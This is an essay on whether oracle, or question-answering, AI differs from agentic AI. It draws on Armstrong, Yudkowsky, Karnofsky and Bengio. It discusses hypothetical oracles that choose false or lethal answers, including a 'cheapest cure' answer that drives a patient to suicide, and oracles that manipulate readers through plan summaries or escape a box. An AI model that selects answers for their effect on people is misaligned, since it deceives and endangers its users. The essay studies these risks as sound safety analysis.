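# Is every answer an action? Whether question-answering AI can be kept separate from acting AI

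## What a question-answering AI is and what the argument claims

A question-answering AI is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. It replies to a question with text, then waits. Researchers who study the dangers of very capable AI call such a system an oracle, a name that LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea is appealing because the disasters people fear from AI mostly involve a machine that does things, such as moving money or copying itself onto other computers. A system that only answers questions seems to leave the actions to people. An old objection is that this separation is an illusion, because answers change what people do.

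A woman with a headache has two medicines, A and B. She asks a question-answering system which one to take, it answers "A", and she takes A. The system did not give her the medicine, but without its answer she might have taken B. The question is whether the system acted by answering her.

The usual definition of an oracle, or question-answering AI, comes from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a journal paper on how to use and control such a system. It defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The word "except" implies that answering is itself an action, just as saying that someone eats no meat except chicken implies that chicken is meat. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, avoids this implication by describing an AI that does not act and only answers. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry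 in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of "genies", systems that carry out commands. On that view, asking an oracle a question is giving it an order. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, went furthest in arguing that answers are actions, in essays from 2008 and 2012.

### Why an answerer seems safer

An AI without manipulators or a factory cannot build its way out of confinement, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* counts that alone as a real gain. People can also check an answer before acting on it. The paper proposes asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, collecting the answers, and then verifying a random sample of perhaps a thousand. Because the sample is chosen after the system has answered, the system cannot behave well only on the questions that will be checked. The woman with the headache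 can likewise ring a pharmacist before she opens the bottle.

The paper's more interesting argument is that people would agree more about what makes an oracle safe than about which values an autonomous AI should have. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but they would all describe a safe oracle as an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper roughly measures this difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Human values take much longer to describe than "answer accurately", so the paper estimates that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle. It adds that this estimate need not be taken too literally.

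The agreement covers "Which medicine relieved headaches faster in trials?" but not obviously "Which medicine should I take?", because B might work more slowly but leave the woman fit to drive, and someone has to decide how much that matters. LessWrong's entry, drawing on a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, separates a question-answerer from an "advisor", which computes what people ought to do and would need a full specification of human values to do so safely. The entry also warns that the two may be hard to tell apart. The woman asked a question-answerer for an advisor's judgment, as nearly anyone in her place would.

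Even the companion paper claims only that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs, and it acknowledges that people remain vulnerable to traps, manipulation and dependence on the machine.

### Command-followers, tools and agents

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into types. Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 15*, a post for a reading group on the book. A command-follower, which Bostrom calls a "genie", carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. Told to get something for a headache, it would order the medicine, arrange the delivery and stop. A tool is software that works out and displays information or plans and leaves the user to decide what to do. For the headache, it might show both medicines side by side, with doses, speed and side effects, and recommend neither. Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, proposed in 2012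 that developers build AI as such tools. There is no sharp line between tools and question-answerers, or oracles. Grace describes oracles as a kind of tool, or as a kind of genie if they are really agents under tight constraint.

"Agent" is harder to define because it has two meanings. The engineering meaning concerns contact with an environment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites the textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, on which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition includes chatbots if a screen counts as an effector. Current usage is often narrower. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) gives a working definition of "agentic AI" as systems that plan and execute sequences of actions, invoking other systems and changing their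 state. The requirement to change state separates agentic AI from conversational assistants. By that standard, a program that replies "A" is an assistant, and one that files an order with the pharmacy is an agent.

In the dispute about oracles, an agent is a system that produces its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. The engineering definition instead depends on whether a system changes the state of other systems. A script that reorders the same medicine every month is an agent only in the engineering sense, because no result guides what it does. If developers tune a chatbot on whether patients come back the next day, it is an agent in the sense used in the oracle dispute, even though it can't act on anything outside the conversation. The objection to oracles matters most for systems like this chatbot, which the engineering definition would classify as mere assistants.

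### Three claims inside one objection

The objection that an oracle acts after all usually arrives as a single thought. It contains three claims, and people slide between them.

1. Every answer has effects.
2. If people act on the answers, the answerer is in effect acting through them.
3. Anyone can convert an answerer into a command-follower at almost no cost.

Each can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the woman uses a small reference program that knows only about medicines A and B and prints a single letter. She reads "A", checks the leaflet for her allergies, rings the pharmacist, and takes A. Every answer this program gives affects what somebody does. But she made the decision, and it would be odd to say that the program took the medicine through her. Adding more code would not enable the program to run errands, because it knows about only two medicines. Pocket calculators,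 which Grace reports as Bostrom's example of a narrow superhuman oracle, are similar. They affect how much people pay in restaurants, but people make the payments themselves.

If the same program runs on a hospital ward where a nurse hands out whatever the screen shows without looking at the chart, it is natural to say that the program is dosing patients through the nurse. Overnight it also prints letters for patients who have already gone home. Nobody reads them, so not every answer has effects. Printing them uses electricity, but that is an effect of running the program and would be the same whichever letter came out. Turning the program into one that follows commands is still as hopeless as before.

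A question-answering AI can be easy to convert into an acting one even when its answers aren't steering anyone. Suppose an engineer has a general-purpose language model on a laptop. A short script could ask it for the next step towards getting medicine A delivered, carry out the reply, and ask again. Converting the model this way would take an evening. So far, though, the engineer has only generated a batch of test answers and deleted them unread, and the few people who consult the model treat it like a well-read friend and make up their own minds.

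The three claims are independent, so a reply to one leaves the others standing. Requiring a pharmacist to approve every answer would keep the nurse from acting on unchecked answers, but it would not stop someone from copying the model and writing the script that turns it into an agent. Securing the model against copying would prevent that, but the nurse would be just as obedient as before. The claim that answers have effects is the safest of the three, at least for answers that somebody reads, but it proves the least because it is equally true of thermometers. The claim that people act as the system's hands depends on how people behave, which varies. The claim about conversion is a matter of engineering, and because it concerns what somebody could build from the answerer, it can be true of a system that has so far done no harm.

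### What European law counts as an output

European lawmakers faced a version of the same problem when defining an AI system. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input what to produce. It gives "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples of output and specifies that such output "can influence" physical or virtual environments. The EU left this wording unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. Its only changes to Article 3 were to rewrite the definition of a safety component and add two definitions about company size.

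An answer to the headache question is a prediction or a recommendation, so the law accepts that answers can have effects. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that AI systems "are not passive". The Commission distinguishes recommendations from decisions. Its example of a recommendation is a hiring system proposing a candidate, whom people then evaluate. In the Commission's view, a recommendation becomes a decision if it is applied automatically. So the letter "A" is a recommendation when the woman reads it but a decision when it triggers an automatic dispenser, even though the software and its output are the same.

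This helps the objector less than it might seem to. The phrase "can influence" requires only that outputs make a difference, and the definition does not depend on why the system gave one output rather than another. Such a broad definition creates little burden if, as the European Commission expects, the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

### Having effects and being chosen for them

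An answer has effects if it changes anything. It is chosen for its effects if the system would have answered differently had those effects been different. A system that chooses answers this way is steering people rather than just happening to influence them.

Let H(m) be how well medicine m works on the woman's headache, and r(a) the medicine she takes after reading answer a. The function r is her reaction function, which gives what happens in the world in response to each possible answer. An evidence-matching system names the medicine m with the highest H(m). A recovery-seeking system gives the answer a with the highest H(r(a)). If she takes whatever medicine the system names, then r(a) = a and the two systems always give the same answer, so nobody could tell them apart by reading their answers.

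Now suppose she distrusts computers and always takes the medicine the system doesn't recommend. If A works better, the evidence-matching system still answers "A", so she takes B and feels worse. The recovery-seeking system answers "B", which is false, so she takes A and feels better. Both systems affect her, but only the recovery-seeking system's answer depends on how she will react to it. That system gives a false answer whenever a false answer works better than the true one. Here the false answer helps her, but a system that chose its answers to get her to come back could give false answers that harm her.

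*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) turns this sort of contrast into a test for intention. A system intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to produce that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not have wanted to light the fire if the money had been coming anyway, so he intended the payment. He would still have lit it if the car had been certain to be wrecked anyway, so that damage was a side effect. Now suppose the answer "B" were also sure to lead to the woman's recovery. For the recovery-seeking system, "B" would then be just as good as "A", so it intended her recovery. For the evidence-matching system, "B" would still be the wrong answer, so it did not intend her recovery.

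The test has a limit, since Alice's car burns either way. Ward and colleagues note that the law also recognizes indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. An objector can fairly say that a developer who knows patients will follow the screen is in the same position as Bob with the car. Showing that a system does not choose its answers for their effects gives some reassurance, because it means nothing is searching through the possible answers for the one that moves people furthest in some direction. But it does not show that the answers are harmless.

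Outputs can also have marked effects even if nothing selected them to have those effects. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI system predicted their choices. The predictions followed a preset policy that participants did not know about and that never changed. Participants' behaviour still diverged depending on which policy they faced (p = 0.002 for the interaction), even though they had repeatedly seen the predictions fail. When the system always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose because people drifted towards doing what it predicted. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed roughly flat.

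It is also hard to know where to look for the choosing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. Neither is a thermostat, which would go on switching in the old way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its engineers would have designed it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. The paper treats most trained AI systems the same way, because the policy is frozen once training stops and will not adapt, while the training process that produced it would have adapted.

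For an oracle, this means that we have to examine its training as well as the finished system. A frozen model will not switch from "A" to "B" because one patient turns contrary, but if its developers trained it on which answers led to recoveries in a population full of contrary patients, it will already have learned to give the false answer "B". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which defends the idea that a system that only predicts can be safe, also locates the danger in training. If developers feed outcomes from after deployment back into training and keep the versions whose predictions were most accurate, they create pressure for the system to influence the outcomes it predicts. If a system tells the woman "you will feel better by noon", and its later versions depend on whether she did, it can improve its record by learning more about headaches or by learning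 which sentences make people report that they feel better.

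## The case that every answer is an action

If developers keep whichever sentences make people report feeling better, almost anyone would agree that the resulting system acts on people. The objection to oracles goes much further, holding that an AI acts simply by answering, even if its developers never used such a signal. Yudkowsky's two essays on the subject are *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) and *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Others extended the objection in an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve colleagues.

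How much the case proves depends on what "action" means, and the word has several senses that are easy to mix up.

### Three ways in which speaking is acting

The philosopher J. L. Austin separated these senses in lectures at Harvard in 1955. The lectures were published after his death as *How to Do Things with Words*, according to the encyclopedia entry *Speech act*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) describes his distinction as having "something like canonical status". Suppose a screen shows the woman with the headache the words "Take medicine A". The locutionary act is saying those words with their ordinary meaning. The illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying them, which here is recommending a medicine. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as her taking A, or getting annoyed and going to bed.

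The same sentence can be used to perform different illocutionary acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. "You will take medicine A at noon" is a forecast in a diary app but closer to an order on a hospital ward.

Austin began by trying to separate utterances that only state facts from utterances that do something, such as promising. He gave this up because someone who says "I state that..." is doing something too. On his later view every answer is an action, which supports the objection to separating question-answering AI from acting AI. But a clerk who reads out train times performs the same kind of act, and people don't usually see that as a cause for concern.

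Perlocutionary acts are closer to what people fear, but they include every effect of an utterance, whether or not the speaker chose the words to produce it. Austin's three labels don't mark that difference, so each step of Yudkowsky's argument needs to be checked for which kind of effect it involves.

### Finding an answer takes optimization

The 2008 essay responds to a common claim by newcomers that an AI that only answers questions wouldn't need goals. Yudkowsky replies that it needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan which information to gather, extract what matters from its data, choose one response from all the possible ones and, if it is to become very intelligent, improve its own code. Almost every possible arrangement of a computer's memory does nothing useful, so a system that gives superhuman answers has hit a very small target.

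Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small the target is within the space of possibilities. The program that chooses between medicines A and B picks one of two options. If someone instead asks for a protein 100 amino acids long that blocks a particular virus, there are 20^100 candidates, or about 10^130, because there are 20 common kinds of amino acid. Even if a billion billion of them worked, the system would have to find one of the roughly 1 in 10^112 candidates that do.

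Answering a question seems not to involve goals because people rarely notice what it requires. When one person asks the time and another says "7:30", neither is aware of pursuing a goal. According to Yudkowsky, the reply required an implicit wish to answer, a highly optimized brain, a watch that cost money, and the skill of turning one's head, which the speaker learned as a curious infant.

The worry is that strong optimization for right answers alone might, as a by-product, produce a system with drives that nobody chose. Natural selection favoured only replication, yet it produced people with drives of their own, who have since altered much of the Earth's land.

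A later commenter on the essay rejected the step from optimization to goals. Toasters toast because they can't do anything else, so they need no goal to keep them toasting. Google's search engine is complicated, but it is a special-purpose system, not a general problem-solver restricted to searching. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which kind of system is inside. On this view, a question-answerer can have subtasks without having subgoals. A program with the subtask of looking up a dose stops if the database is offline, while one with the subgoal of getting the dose would look for another way to get it.

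Someone who signed as Shane had made a similar point in 2008, proposing a system that only turns its data into a huge probability distribution, which people then inspect. Shane compared it to a file-compression program running on an absurdly large computer. Yudkowsky answered that such a system would have to write and run programs to model its surroundings. Asking it what a hostile AI would do might therefore start a hostile AI running inside the model, and that AI could produce information that tempts or hacks the person reading it. Another commenter, Vladimir, thought that assembling accurate beliefs was a goal like any other and would give a system the usual reasons to acquire computing power. But Vladimir couldn't say why some systems try to compute outside their box while a PC running a complicated algorithm is as harmless as a rock, and so conceded that the argument wasn't conclusive.

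The commenters seem to have the stronger argument about agency. The protein search hits a tiny target in the space of proteins, whereas an agent aims at a target in the space of possible futures. In Austin's terms, the premise requires only the locutionary act, because the optimization ends once the words are ready. The worry about by-products is still serious, but it concerns what training might create by accident, not whether the answers themselves are actions.

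### No effects except through answers

The proposer in Yudkowsky's imagined conversation next proposes putting the AI in a solid box, so that it can affect the world only by talking to people. Yudkowsky objects that people are not secure systems. The proposer then suggests writing the restriction into the AI's goals, so that any effect on the world counts as infinitely bad unless it comes from talking to the programmers through the proper channel.

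But computing is a physical process. When a hard drive spins and its head moves, its gravity shifts objects outside the room by perhaps the diameter of a neutron, and chaotic physics can amplify such a shift into something large. So every option open to the AI breaks the rule, and if U(a) is the value of option a, then U(a) = −∞ for every a. This holds even if the forbidden effects are merely possible, because an option with any chance p > 0 of causing one has an expected value that includes p × (−∞), which is still −∞. The rule therefore gives the AI no guidance about which option to choose.

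Yudkowsky admits that an infinite penalty is a silly first attempt. A finite penalty would at least rank the options, but then somebody has to decide which effects count and by how much. Warming the room should presumably carry no penalty. Persuading the night cleaner to plug in a network cable should carry a large one, even though the AI would do it by talking. The exemption for answers is just as hard to write, because "answering the programmers' questions in the way they meant them" is a category that people use but that has no definition in physics. Yudkowsky argues that specifying an oracle brings back much of the difficulty its proponents hoped to avoid, not that building one is impossible.

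The hard drive example involves no speech act in any of Austin's senses, since the head would move in much the same way if the machine were printing nonsense. The example is a problem for a particular design, in which the AI cares about the state of the world and its builders try to block all its effects except its answers. An AI with no preferences about the world doesn't need that restriction. A pocket calculator also pulls on nearby objects, and its designers didn't have to make an exception for that. The argument therefore applies only to an answerer that is already an agent, and it can't show that an answerer is one.

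### An answerer that doesn't care

Suppose the builders manage to make their oracle. Yudkowsky asks whether it considers the consequences of its answers and cares about them as its users do, so that it would warn them if they were about to lose something of value. An oracle with no regard for consequences will recommend medicine A, the faster one, to a woman who is about to drive, without mentioning that it makes people drowsy. Giving the oracle the right regard for consequences requires an account of human values, and supplying that account was the original hard problem.

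Yudkowsky adds that an oracle with such an account would hardly need people to question it, because it could work out which questions they ought to ask. Similarly, if an oracle could correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?", building it must have been at least as hard as building that AI. But this argument covers only an oracle that can answer everything. One that replied "I don't know" to that question might still be useful for questions about headaches.

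People also decide how to use the answers. Politicians can launch nuclear weapons they couldn't have invented, and Yudkowsky expects more trouble when people direct superhuman abilities with ordinary human judgment. One commenter imagined someone asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that works.

This may be the essay's most persuasive point about danger, but it does little to show that the answerer is an agent. It concerns what happens after people read the answer, which Austin called the perlocutionary act, and it assumes that the answerer is not steering towards any particular result. Such an oracle would be dangerous in the way an unlabelled bottle is, without aiming at harm. Defenders of oracles see this indifference to results as the main safety feature, because they think safety depends on how a system selects its answers.

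### Explanations as moves

Karnofsky, whose model for a safe tool was Google Maps, sketched how such a program would work. It builds a scoring function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action and stores the action with the highest score. Its last line reports that action, whereas an agent would carry it out.

Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2012 reply that no program can run through every possible action. An algorithm that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves took about thirty years to develop, and even that algorithm didn't find the shortest solution to each cube. An AI with a harder problem will settle for a good plan that its search method finds easily. The user then chooses from whatever plans the search happened to reach.

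Producing the report is harder still. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason is a search tree containing billions of sequences of moves. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein folds as the AI predicts. A useful report has to leave out nearly everything, so the program needs a way to decide what to include. Yudkowsky describes a possible formal version, in which the program models the user and the universe, predicts how closely the user's beliefs will correspond to reality, and selects among "explanation-actions" on that basis.

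Under the formal version of "describe the consequences", the program picks the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth. It therefore chooses its sentences by what they will do to the reader's mind, much as a chess program chooses moves by what they will do to the position, rather than simply copying facts onto a screen. Austin would call the reader's change of belief a perlocutionary effect, and here that effect explains the choice of words. An answerer that works this way is an agent in the strict sense, even if its only aim is a well-informed user.

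Designers could instead use a fixed report format and no model of the reader, as a route planner does when it gives every driver the distance and expected time. That would be fine for roads but probably useless for the cancer protein. Yudkowsky's point is strongest where the system understands far more than its reader, because a fixed format fails there and designers will be most tempted to let the program work out what the reader needs to hear.

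### The cheapest cure

A commenter using the name Viliam_Bur supplied the example that Yudkowsky uses to show how answering questions could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will inevitably die soon and that this information is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will react by committing suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

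Fixing the objective takes more than adding that patients should stay alive, as some invented figures show. Suppose the system has three possible answers. The honest answer is that a treatment cures 70% of patients. The rosy answer is that it cures everybody, which is false, but patients who believe it finish the course, so 75% of them recover. The fatal answer is Viliam_Bur's.

Accuracy can be measured as the average squared difference between the probability of recovery that patients believe after reading the answer and what happens to them (1 for recovery, 0 for none), with lower scores being better. The honest answer scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The rosy answer is wrong about a quarter of its readers and scores 0.25. The fatal answer scores almost zero, because its readers expect not to recover and don't.

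| Answer | Disease gone | Cost | Patient recovers | Error in patient's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | treatment | 70% | 0.21 |
| Rosy | 75% | treatment | 75% | 0.25 |
| Fatal | 100% | none | 0% | 0.00 |

A program that looks for the easiest way to make the disease go away gives the fatal answer. If the programmers instead score the accuracy of the patient's beliefs, the program still gives the fatal answer, which comes true because the patient believes it. Forecasts in general share this problem. If the programmers score how well things turn out for the patient, the program gives the rosy answer instead. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point that an AI that scores only outcomes might tell people something false if acting on it has good results. Scoring the patient's happiness would push the program towards convincing people to take drugs.

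None of these objectives leads the program to give the honest answer. The natural next step is to combine two of them, for instance by scoring each answer as the recovery rate minus k times the error, where k sets how much accuracy matters. The honest answer scores 0.70 − 0.21k, the rosy one 0.75 − 0.25k and the fatal one 0, so the honest answer wins only if k is between 1.25 and about 3.3. If k is lower, the program gives the rosy answer, which is a helpful lie, and if k is higher, accuracy outweighs survival and the program gives the fatal answer.

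The range of k that works also changes with the disease. Suppose a second disease responds to treatment in only 20% of patients, or 25% if they believe the rosy answer. The honest answer then comes out best only if k is between about 0.08 and 1.25. A programmer who chose k = 2 after testing the first disease would have built a system that gives the fatal answer to patients with the second. Yudkowsky does not claim that any particular failure is certain, but he offers to show a neutral judge how the mathematics of any sufficiently precise specification would go wrong.

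That offer may be too confident. Every objective that failed here includes the patient's reaction, either directly or through the results of that reaction. A program that had to print whatever the trials support, with no term for what the patient believes or does next, would give the honest answer for both diseases, though it might word the answer badly and would not take the patient's despair into account. The example is strong evidence that slight errors in an objective can be lethal once the objective includes the reader's reaction, but it is no evidence that every objective must include that reaction.

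### Advice and relabelling in the 2025 discussion

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system they describe as non-agentic. One part generates theories to explain data and another answers questions with probabilities. Critics brought back the old objection. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* describes someone who asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes a similar case about oracles in general. It questions whether a researcher who promises to inspect the plans and discard the unfriendly ones can tell which those are, and argues that choosing the plans is the hard part. These are good reasons to be nervous about asking for plans. But the agent is only described in the answer, and describing how to build an agent does not make the answer itself an agent.

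An opponent in the discussion of the paper summarised one commenter's position as a kind of no-free-lunch theorem, in which either nobody acts on an oracle's outputs or the oracle is as much an agent as any other system. The position is appealing because, if the oracle takes in observations and works out what to do, and its users then do it, the world ends up as it would have if a single machine had done everything.

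This argument is too broad as a general claim, because it would also apply to a river gauge. If a town evacuates whenever the gauge passes five metres, the town and the gauge together behave purposefully. But the gauge reports the same level whatever the town does, so it is less of an agent than the mayor. Another participant asked a narrower question, which is harder to dismiss. Could a system trained purely for truth still push the world in some direction when people use it in the most obvious way, such as by asking it what code to put into a robot and then installing that code? In that case, nobody evaluates the answer before it takes effect.

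The paper contrasts a chess-playing AI, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which isn't. The commenter Raymond D objected that one could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality. If someone then plays its top-graded move each turn, the classifier has become a chess player, though nothing inside the model has changed. Similarly, describing a language model as "merely" predicting the next piece of text reveals very little.

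The classifier computes a grade Q(s, m) for each move m in a position s, and the player uses the same function Q to choose the move with the highest grade. This works because a good chess move is one that tends to lead to a win, so the classifier has already learned which actions bring about which outcomes. A classifier that sorted moves by whether they appeared in a Victorian manual would make a poor player. Unlike "What is the melting point of medicine A?", the question "Which medicine works best?" also requires grading actions by their outcomes, and once the woman has the answer, she only has to take the medicine. Answers to questions about what to do therefore provide nearly everything that an agent needs.

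The classifier still isn't trying to win. If its developers rewarded only correct grades and an operator started playing the lowest-graded move each turn, it would keep grading correctly and lose. In the same way, the evidence-matching system keeps naming the better medicine to a patient who always takes the worse one. So whether a system is safe, or is an agent, doesn't depend on whether we call its outputs classifications or moves.

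Bengio and colleagues argue that their training objective has a single best solution, which a system approaches as it gets more computing power. Raymond D replied that several models of the world might fit the same data, each giving consistent answers to every question, and that a sufficiently superintelligent system could choose between them without anyone being able to detect it. If so, truth doesn't fully determine the answer, and something else could influence the choice. This would be less of a problem for a system that reported how probable each model was. That a hidden agent could influence the choice also doesn't show that there is one. Overall, Raymond D thought that agency is a spectrum, that the paper's proposals probably push systems away from agency, and that the safeguards look as if they would break down at superhuman levels of ability.

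### Agency or influence

Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, proposes reserving the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". This narrower meaning is closer to how philosophers of action use the word, and it works quite well as a test here. Whether the woman takes medicine A isn't up to the small reference program, but it is at least partly up to a system that has compared what she would do after reading each possible sentence. Only the premise about explanation-actions describes such a system, and it does so by assuming a particular design.

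The commenter who separated subtasks from goals compared two rooms. In one, an oracle answers scientific questions on slips of paper. In the other, a team of scientists answers the same questions by doing laboratory work. If both rooms return the same slips, it seems odd to call only the oracle's room dangerous, and society is responsible for using the slips well, as it is now. Somebody objected that the oracle might return a protein that technically satisfies the request but destroys the world. People don't fear this from scientists because they think scientists don't want to destroy the world.

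The objection is right, even if the oracle is not an agent. Many proteins might satisfy the request as worded, including catastrophic ones that the scientists would reject without being asked. A search that checks only the wording wouldn't rule those out, so one of them may end up on the slip, even though nothing in the system aims at harm or is affected by what happens to the slip. That answer could kill as many people as one chosen by an agent.

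The difference matters for prevention. An agent pursuing a particular result will look for ways around whatever checks people add. A bad protein from a careless search doesn't adapt, so a second laboratory has a fair chance of catching it. That chance depends on how much it helps people to see a plan before anyone carries it out. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2012 reply that he had thought a good deal about that question without making much progress on a precise answer.

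## The case that showing a plan differs from carrying it out

Karnofsky thought it would help people a great deal to see a plan before a machine carried it out. In 2011 he was running GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and looking into the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He questioned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, in a phone call and a month of emails that the two later made public (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn feared a machine that would overtake people before they had time to react. Karnofsky didn't see why such a machine would have to act. He argued that if a computer can work out how the world would respond to each possible action, its programmers can have it print the results and stop.

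Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic. Computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight, by running procedures that people already understood. If researchers came to understand prediction equally well, he expected computers to overtake people at it just as quickly, without ever rewriting their own code or deciding to acquire more hardware.

### The program and its last line

Tallinn doubted that anyone could separate harmless predictors from systems with goals, since nearly every AI has parts that maximise something. Karnofsky answered with the short program that Yudkowsky later criticised. In simplified form, it runs like this:

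```
score = build_score(user's request)
for each action in the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) is the highest so far: best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky required this line only to interpret requests as well as a person would. If a driver wants to get to the airport, the rule gives quicker journeys higher scores. The second line goes through a list of possible actions that stays fixed while the program runs. The third line predicts each action's outcome from a fixed data set too large for anyone to digest. Karnofsky thought only this line had to exceed what people and computers could already do. The fourth line keeps the action with the highest score. The last line displays that action, broken into steps, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

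An agent could share its first four lines with a program that only shows its plan, but end with `execute(best)`. Karnofsky drew this contrast in his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and argued that the last line makes an enormous difference to safety. A driver who dislikes the route on the screen can ignore it, ask for one that uses a different road, or change the destination. They can also check the map to see why the route goes north first, and turn round if the road is flooded.

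Karnofsky's deeper reason was that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He imagined the institute building an AI with carefully designed values and having 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because everything would depend on an untested theory. With a tool, people can find mistakes in a plan before carrying it out. He was willing to automate more once reviewers had seen particular steps work reliably.

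Karnofsky also thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone. Google Maps scores routes, and a misleading display wouldn't raise any route's score. He accepted that one could describe any program as pursuing some goal. A reader quoted in *Superintelligence 16*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested that the goal of Google Maps would be to arrange the pixels on the screen to show the shortest route, and that almost nothing else would count toward that goal.

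This is why Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracles that the institute discussed, which he took to be agents locked in a box. A boxed agent might try to get out, but a tool has no goal that escaping would serve. Tallinn tested this by asking what the program would do with an extremely hard math question. He worried that it might convert the planet into computing hardware to find the answer. Karnofsky's program can't do that, because it only runs through its list on the machine it has. If more data would help, it can recommend collecting some. That is a good reply for a program with this structure, but it doesn't show that anybody can build a powerful AI this way.

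### Lists that are hard to use

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), a reply to Karnofsky, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a superintelligent program to prevent human suffering. In the convenient case, it returns two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, while people using a tool would choose the second.

Armstrong expects a much longer list. It might begin with plans to kill everyone by engineered plague, then nuclear weapons, then tiny robots, followed by ways of lobotomising everyone. Good plans might not appear at all. He concedes that even this list would be very useful, because engineers could see that the scoring rule was wrong and correct it before anyone got hurt. After a few rounds of correction, a plan worth carrying out might come near the top. This is largely Karnofsky's argument about feedback.

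The more serious problem is that nobody could judge a dangerous plan from its steps alone. The plan would tell people to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and send a certain email to a politician. Their judgement would depend on how well the program summarised the consequences.

Armstrong then asks what rule the program should use to write summaries. If it looks for summaries that people in the future will agree were good, it could recommend a plan that kills everyone and describe it as a cure, since nobody would be left to disagree. It could also recommend a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree. Letting people choose the best of several summaries wouldn't help, because they don't know what really happens in the plan. Engineers could train the program on small problems where they know the answer, but that wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect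 the whole world. Armstrong concludes that writing the summary is nearly the whole problem.

Some people who replied to Armstrong thought he had criticized a different kind of system from the one Karnofsky meant. One said Karnofsky seemed to have in mind a transparent, less powerful system whose reasoning engineers could inspect, as they do with ordinary software. Another gave the example of a spam filter that uses the words in an email to estimate how likely it is to be spam. Nobody can make sense of every number inside the filter, but engineers know how it works and what to adjust. A third replied that most of the better methods were already harder to understand than that filter.

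### Explaining a plan

Yudkowsky's examples of Deep Blue's billions of positions and the cancer protein raise the same difficulty, because in both cases the full reasons are useless to a human reader. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky tried to show that the reporting step need not involve any choice of what to make the reader believe. His program would calculate the best policy for AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It would use one fixed method to print the policy and another to answer questions about the policy's effects, and it would contain no code for carrying the policy out. People would study the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means.

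Yudkowsky replied that AIXI contains nothing that a fixed method could print. It predicts only its own sensory input, by combining a vast number of programs whose inner workings nobody can interpret, and its plans are just sequences of outputs.

He thought that even a question like "What will the effects be?" was harder than it looked. For example, one of two ways of getting his grandmother out of a burning house might destroy her music collection. A report that lists every physical effect would never end, so the program needs a way to pick out this one as something that matters to her. Karnofsky's fixed method can be free of any aim to influence the reader, but somebody still has to decide in advance which effects it should mention.

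Karnofsky answered that ordinary software had overcome such difficulties many times. He couldn't make sense of a printout of Google Maps's calculations, but the route map on the screen told him what he needed to know. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to settle the matter. The system that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to recommend films, blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily say why it had recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out and had used them to improve it. Neither offered evidence on this point.

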